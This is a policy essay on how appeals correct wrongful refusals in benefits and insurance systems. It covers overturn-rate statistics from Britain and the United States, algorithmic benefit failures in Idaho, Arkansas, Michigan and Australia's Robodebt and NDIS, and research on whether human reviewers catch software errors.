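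Here, appeals correct 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, of the wrongful refusals. A perfect tribunal would raise the number of corrections only from 16 to 20. If the tribunal stayed the same but 40 percent of the wrongly refused households appealed, the city would correct 64 mistakes. Getting more people to appeal therefore matters more here than improving the hearings, and a letter that mentions the £600 could persuade more households to appeal.

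Agencies seldom know how many of their refusals are wrong, so they publish the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the tribunal reverses. Suppose five households that the city correctly refused also appeal, and all five lose. The tribunal has then reversed 16 of 25 decisions, an overturn rate of 64 percent, although one refusal in five was wrong and appeals corrected few of them. A high overturn rate therefore doesn't prove that the appeal system works or that most refusals are wrong.

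The overturn rate can also fall when appeals correct more mistakes. Suppose the city writes clearer letters, and 80 wrongly refused households and 60 correctly refused ones now appeal. If the tribunal still rules for 80 percent of the wrongly refused households and none of the others, it reverses 64 of 140 decisions, or 46 percent. That is 18 points lower than before, even though four times as many mistakes are corrected.

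### Appeal rates in Britain and the United States

Official figures also show few appeals and many reversals. They cover decisions that people made as well as any that software influenced, so they are better evidence about appeal systems than about AI.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration in 20 percent of cases, and 16 percent of completed reconsiderations changed the award. Of all the initial decisions, claimants appealed 7 percent and tribunals overturned 3 percent. Tribunals overturned 65 percent of the decisions that reached a hearing.

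In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the government funds for older and disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denials in 2024, and that 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 93 were at least partly reversed and 885 were never appealed.

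| Programme | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| PIP, initial decisions, 2021–25 | 7% of decisions | 65% of those heard |
| PIP, reviews of existing awards, 2021–25 | 4% of reviews | 80% of those heard |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of denials | 80.7% of appeals, fully or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% of appeals |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% of appeals |
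| Affordable Care Act Marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% of appeals |

The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the apparent fall in Medicare Advantage from 80.7 to 67 percent may not be real. The British and American appeal rates are also not directly comparable, because the British rate counts appeals against all decisions, including awards that claimants thought too low, while the American rate counts only appeals against denials.

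The most recent British figures are in the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). From April to June, tribunals overturned 67 percent of the PIP decisions they heard and 45 percent of those on Universal Credit. At the end of June, 129,000 benefit and child support cases were waiting, 63 percent more than a year earlier. Cases took 37 weeks on average, long enough that a tenant behind on her rent could lose her home.

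### Who appeals, and why it matters

These overturn rates don't measure how many of the original decisions were wrong, because people who believe they have a good case are more likely to appeal. That pushes the overturn rate above the error rate among all refusals, so we can't assume tribunals would overturn 65 percent of all PIP refusals.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the original decision-maker made a mistake. KFF notes that an insurer may have denied a request because documents were missing, then approved it once the doctor supplied them. At a PIP hearing, a claimant can describe how she cooks with arthritis, which the official who refused her claim may never have heard. The refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence available, even though she was entitled to the money all along.

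Agencies also affect the overturn rate by conceding cases before the hearing. Suppose 100 people appeal and 60 deserve to win. If the agency concedes 40 of those cases early, the tribunal hears the remaining 60 and reverses 20. The overturn rate is then 33 percent, even though all 60 deserving people get their money. When claimants appealed reviews of existing PIP awards, the DWP changed its decision in their favour in 45 percent of appeals before a tribunal heard them, and lost 80 percent of the hearings that took place.

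People who don't appeal may have had good cases. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that between 2013 and 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions left 780,000 Personal Independence Payment awards unchanged after reconsideration. Only 46 percent of those claimants appealed, although 67 percent of appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. The other 420,000 probably had weaker cases on average. But if even one in five of them would have won, 84,000 people went without benefits they were entitled to.

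### Idaho's budget spreadsheet

Benefits agencies have also used software whose results they couldn't justify or explain. Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe two American cases in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*. Both concern home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer and disabled people.

In 2011 Idaho began using a formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor scored each person's need for help with tasks such as eating and dressing, then entered the scores into a digital tool that calculated the budget. The budget for Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012.

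The state had built the formula from 733 of 3,512 records, because it considered the others incomplete or unreliable. It knew the formula needed yearly updates to reflect current costs but didn't make them. Assessors also had to copy information from about 17 pages onto worksheets by hand, which made typing errors likely.

Idaho's notices didn't explain the cuts, and the state wouldn't give people a copy of the assessment form. Lawyers at the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, learned of the problem when many people called to ask why their budgets had shrunk. They sued, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, grew to cover more than 4,000 people. The state didn't have to reveal the formula, which was in an Excel spreadsheet, until the lawsuit.

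In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced such arbitrary results that it violated due process. He ordered the state to tell people their assessment scores and the observations behind those scores, and to ensure that everyone had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. But he didn't require the notices to mention the budget tool, so a person could learn that she had scored 3 for eating but not that the formula was bad at converting scores into money.

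### Arkansas and the missing diagnosis

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed. His mother would have lost her pay for looking after him, and the family began to consider a nursing home.

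A lawsuit, in which lawyers could question the people responsible for the system, revealed mistakes in the software that the state hadn't noticed. Lecher (2018), in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, reports that a vendor had used a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours.

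A federal court found the state's notices inadequate and ordered it to explain each cut by referring specifically to the person's assessment, her group and the algorithm. The explanations the court required were much closer to faithful than Idaho's notices were. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because officials hadn't properly notified the public beforehand.

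A court can strike down one system without making the agency better at testing the next. *Victories Against AI*, the litigators' own account, describes how the state replaced the algorithm with another that led to severe cuts for a different group of disabled and elderly people, so the lawyers had to sue again.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. It compared claims with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as signs of fraud. Sometimes it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who lost her job halfway through appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. If she didn't answer the state's questions within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone examining the case.

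The notices gave her little chance to defend herself. The state used a multiple-choice questionnaire to ask whether she had intentionally given false information, but didn't tell her why it suspected her. It posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. On top of repayment, the state could charge a penalty of up to four times the amount in dispute and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

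Brown and colleagues put the total at roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, five times as many as under the previous system. Lawyers challenged the computer-only fraud findings in court in 2015, and the state stopped making them that year. It then reviewed about 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. The state refunded money and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

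The refunds came too late for some people. An appeal can return the money a person paid, but it can't easily undo a bankruptcy. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among people in several countries whom such systems have wrongly accused of fraud.

### Robodebt and the rulings nobody followed

Australia's Robodebt system made a similar mistake by averaging people's annual income over the year. In its early letters, the department asked people to confirm their income online but didn't explain that it would otherwise average that income. People who didn't reply, or who confirmed a correct annual figure, could then be billed for money they didn't owe.

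Some recipients appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against the rulings, but it applied each one only to the person concerned and kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

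The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected and added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

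Robodebt shows the limits of individual appeals better than the American cases do. Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, which understood the mistake more than two years before the government stopped making it. But no rule required the department to apply what it had learned from one case to the others.

### Seventy-one lawsuits

These four cases are famous partly because they went so badly. Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* looks for a wider pattern in 71 American court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The systems departed from the law because of errors in turning legal requirements into computer logic. These errors came from flawed data, poor design choices and limits on what such systems can do.

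Idaho's 733 records are an example of flawed data, while Michigan's system treated silence as guilt by design. Gules-Guctas concludes that the errors are a systemic governance problem and that agencies need legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixing faults afterwards.

Court dockets can show how systems fail but not how often, because they leave out people who never found a lawyer and systems that work well enough that nobody sues. Still, the pattern helps explain why deciding appeals one at a time is such a slow remedy. If the city's software counts gifts as income, it will do so for every applicant who receives one.

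### Reopening cases that nobody appealed

Suppose 60 of the rent fund's 200 wrongful refusals happened because the software counted gifts. On average, about five of the 16 successful appeals would concern gifts. If the city searched every refusal for money from relatives after the first of these appeals, it could correct all 60. With the 11 other successful appeals, the total would be 71 corrections instead of 16.

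The DWP has run several searches of this kind after courts ruled that it had misinterpreted the PIP rules. The mistakes were legal, and case managers reviewed the files, but the results suggest what agencies could achieve after finding a software fault. In MM, a 2019 case, the Supreme Court ruled on what counts as social support for people who struggle to meet others. Timms (2026), the minister for social security and disability, told Parliament that the DWP had reviewed 350,000 cases and made 48,000 back payments totalling £270 million.

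A second group of claimants had to ask for a review. The DWP thought they might have benefited from one part of the MM ruling, and it invited about 275,000 of them to get in touch. About 4,800 requested a review, or fewer than 2 percent, according to DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026). Most of the others may have judged correctly that the ruling didn't affect them. But the letter left them to work that out for themselves, which would have been a poor way to find any who were owed money.

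How many people benefit depends on how precisely the agency can identify them:

| Ruling | Cases reviewed | People or cases paid |
|---|---|---|
| KT&SH (washing safely with hearing loss) | About 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| MM (social support) | 350,000 | 48,000 |
| LB (managing therapy) | 44,000 | Fewer than 100 |
| MH and RJ (by January 2020) | 720,000 and 820,000, mostly the same cases | 5,900 |

The figures for KT&SH and for MH and RJ come from ministers' statements to the UK Parliament. For KT&SH, officials could search for claimants whom the DWP had already assessed as needing a hearing aid. The therapy ruling was harder to match to a field in the records, and almost none of that work led to a payment.

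Software could make these searches much cheaper. If the city keeps every application and the version of the program that assessed it, it can correct the fault, rerun a year's refusals overnight and have staff check only the decisions that change. It should also do this promptly; the MM exercise finished in November 2025, more than six years after the judgment.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistake?

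Many laws rely on a person to correct a machine's mistakes before they do harm. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight and found that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. He also found that agencies can use the policies to justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it. That person may also take the blame if something goes wrong.

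Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require the agency to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then get to review the justification and evidence.

Experiments support much of the criticism, though people don't always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because a recent childcare benefits scandal had made them aware of the danger.

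Evidence from real work is also encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screened reports of child neglect and abuse. A technical fault had caused their software to show some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare each score with other information about the family. A caseworker who sees only a total of £2,300 and an "accept" button has no other information to compare with the total.

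Showing reviewers the software's reasons often fails to help them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its estimate were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments than those who saw only the estimate. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded participants.

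*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, GPT-4's written reasons made screeners at MIT Solve more likely to follow it on subjective criteria.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with advice from an AI system. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. They didn't help when checking took just as much work with the explanation as without it.

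That suggests a caseworker should see the specific evidence behind a rejection. With an explanation such as "I counted these four deposits as income", linked to each line of the bank statement, she can find the sister's name in seconds. "This applicant's finances appear comfortable" gives her nothing to check. No experiment here tested this on benefit claims, so an agency should try it on past cases with known mistakes and count how many its staff catch.

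### Computer-generated disability budgets in Australia

Even after Robodebt, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for about 750,000 people, has planned to limit appeals against automated decisions. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) describes a staff briefing about a new way of setting budgets. An assessor interviews the participant and fills in a questionnaire, and a tool called I-CAN then generates the budget. Staff can accept the assessment or ask for a new one, but they can't change the amount.

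The briefing described a similar limit on the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal has been able to change a participant's plan itself, but under the new system it could only send the case back to the agency for another assessment. *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* (Lyons, 2025) reported that executives had confirmed this to the Senate. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency, 76 percent more than the year before, and the decision changed in 73 percent of cases.

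The agency argues that the new method will be more consistent and will save participants from paying for medical reports. A spokesperson also denied that the system was automated, saying that trained people carry out the assessments. People do conduct the interview, but the budget is automated, and staff can't alter it even if they think it is wrong.

Suppose the tool gives a woman A$40,000, and she convinces the tribunal that she needs A$55,000 because she can't turn over in bed without help. The tribunal orders a new assessment. If the first assessment left out her needs at night, the new one can correct that. But if the tool gives too little weight to night care, even an accurate assessment will produce A$40,000 again, despite her successful appeal.

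Parliament passed a further law on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026). The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says the bill allows automated decision-making within the scheme, with protections and requirements. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives processing claims and payments as examples of what the government will automate.

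Brennan and colleagues read the original bill much more broadly. In their May submission to the Senate, they objected that it expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, which they believed no Australian law had done before. They also warned of hidden limits on internal and external review, and wanted people to be able to appeal an automated decision wherever they could have appealed the same decision by an official. A post by UTS (2026), the Sydney university where they work, adds that many of these decisions have no single right answer, so somebody has to weigh the person's circumstances.

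The government later added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This could help advocates spot a fault early, but it doesn't give a participant a reason for her own budget or give the tribunal power to correct it.

Australia has tried a similar approach in aged care. Since 2024, assessors have had to accept the funding level an assessment tool produces. Brennan and colleagues report 834 requests for review by March 2026 and an investigation by the Ombudsman. We can't tell how accurate the tool is without knowing how many of those requests succeeded. But because assessors can't override the tool, one who spots a mistake has to leave it for the older person to challenge.

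### Changes that agencies have tried

There is evidence that some changes can improve appeals. In 2019 the DWP began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. Other changes that year may have contributed to the rise, and the share has since fallen to 26 percent. Even so, a phone call is much cheaper than a hearing, and the claimant doesn't have to wait for a tribunal date.

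Automatic independent review may also help. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans have no automatic outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review could encourage Medicare Advantage insurers to take the first appeal more seriously, which may be why they overturn a larger share of their denials. But the programmes and their patients differ in other ways, and rates vary widely even within Medicare Advantage, where Centene overturned more than 90 percent of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente 40 percent.

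In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly chose which people with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts would be offered free representation by a Harvard student legal clinic. The offer had no statistically significant effect on the chance of winning, and it delayed the cases. But some of those who got no offer found help elsewhere. Everyone in the study also already had an appeal under way, so it didn't test whether free advice would persuade more wrongly refused people to appeal, and 180 of the 200 people the rent fund wrongly refuses never do.

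### Changes that still need testing

**Continuing payments.** *Goldberg v. Kelly* protected welfare recipients from losing their income before a hearing. Extending that protection to other benefits would cost less than it seems. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing £100 a week, their cases take 37 weeks and 65 win. Paying them all while they wait would cost £370,000, but the agency would owe the winners £240,500 of that anyway. The extra cost is £129,500, less whatever the agency recovers from the losers. Continued payment might attract weaker appeals, and it can't help first-time applicants, who have no payment to continue.

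A claimant needs to see the facts the software used about her, and her adviser may need to know how it used them. *Unemployment Benefits ID Checks*, by the same Arkansas litigators, describes how the state refused to disclose the workings of an algorithm for detecting unemployment fraud until the state Supreme Court ordered it to. In West Virginia, a court approved a simpler arrangement that lets people report errors in their care budget to the state before having to appeal. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024) argues that agencies should design systems from the start so that people can contest the results.

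A tribunal can correct a fault in the formula only if it can set a different amount from the one the formula produced. Reviewers with that power will sometimes make a correct decision worse, so the agency should record each change they make and later check a sample.

**Simpler ways to appeal.** In research for the DWP, PIP claimants asked for quicker decisions, an online option and a reconsideration form in the same envelope as the decision. Including the form would cost very little, and the DWP could test it by sending it to a randomly chosen half of refused claimants.

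US insurers had to publish their overturn rates for 2025, but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports zero percent may have rejected every appeal or received none. Agencies should publish the number of refusals, appeals and reversals, the reason for each kind of reversal, and the number of similar cases they reopened.

Even complete appeal statistics leave out people who never appealed. To estimate how many of them it wrongly turned away, the city would have to recheck a random sample of their refusals. If it rechecked 100 of the 975 refusals that nobody appealed, it would find about 18 mistakes. The city could not estimate the number of wrongful refusals from its 64 percent overturn rate, which covers only cases that people appealed.
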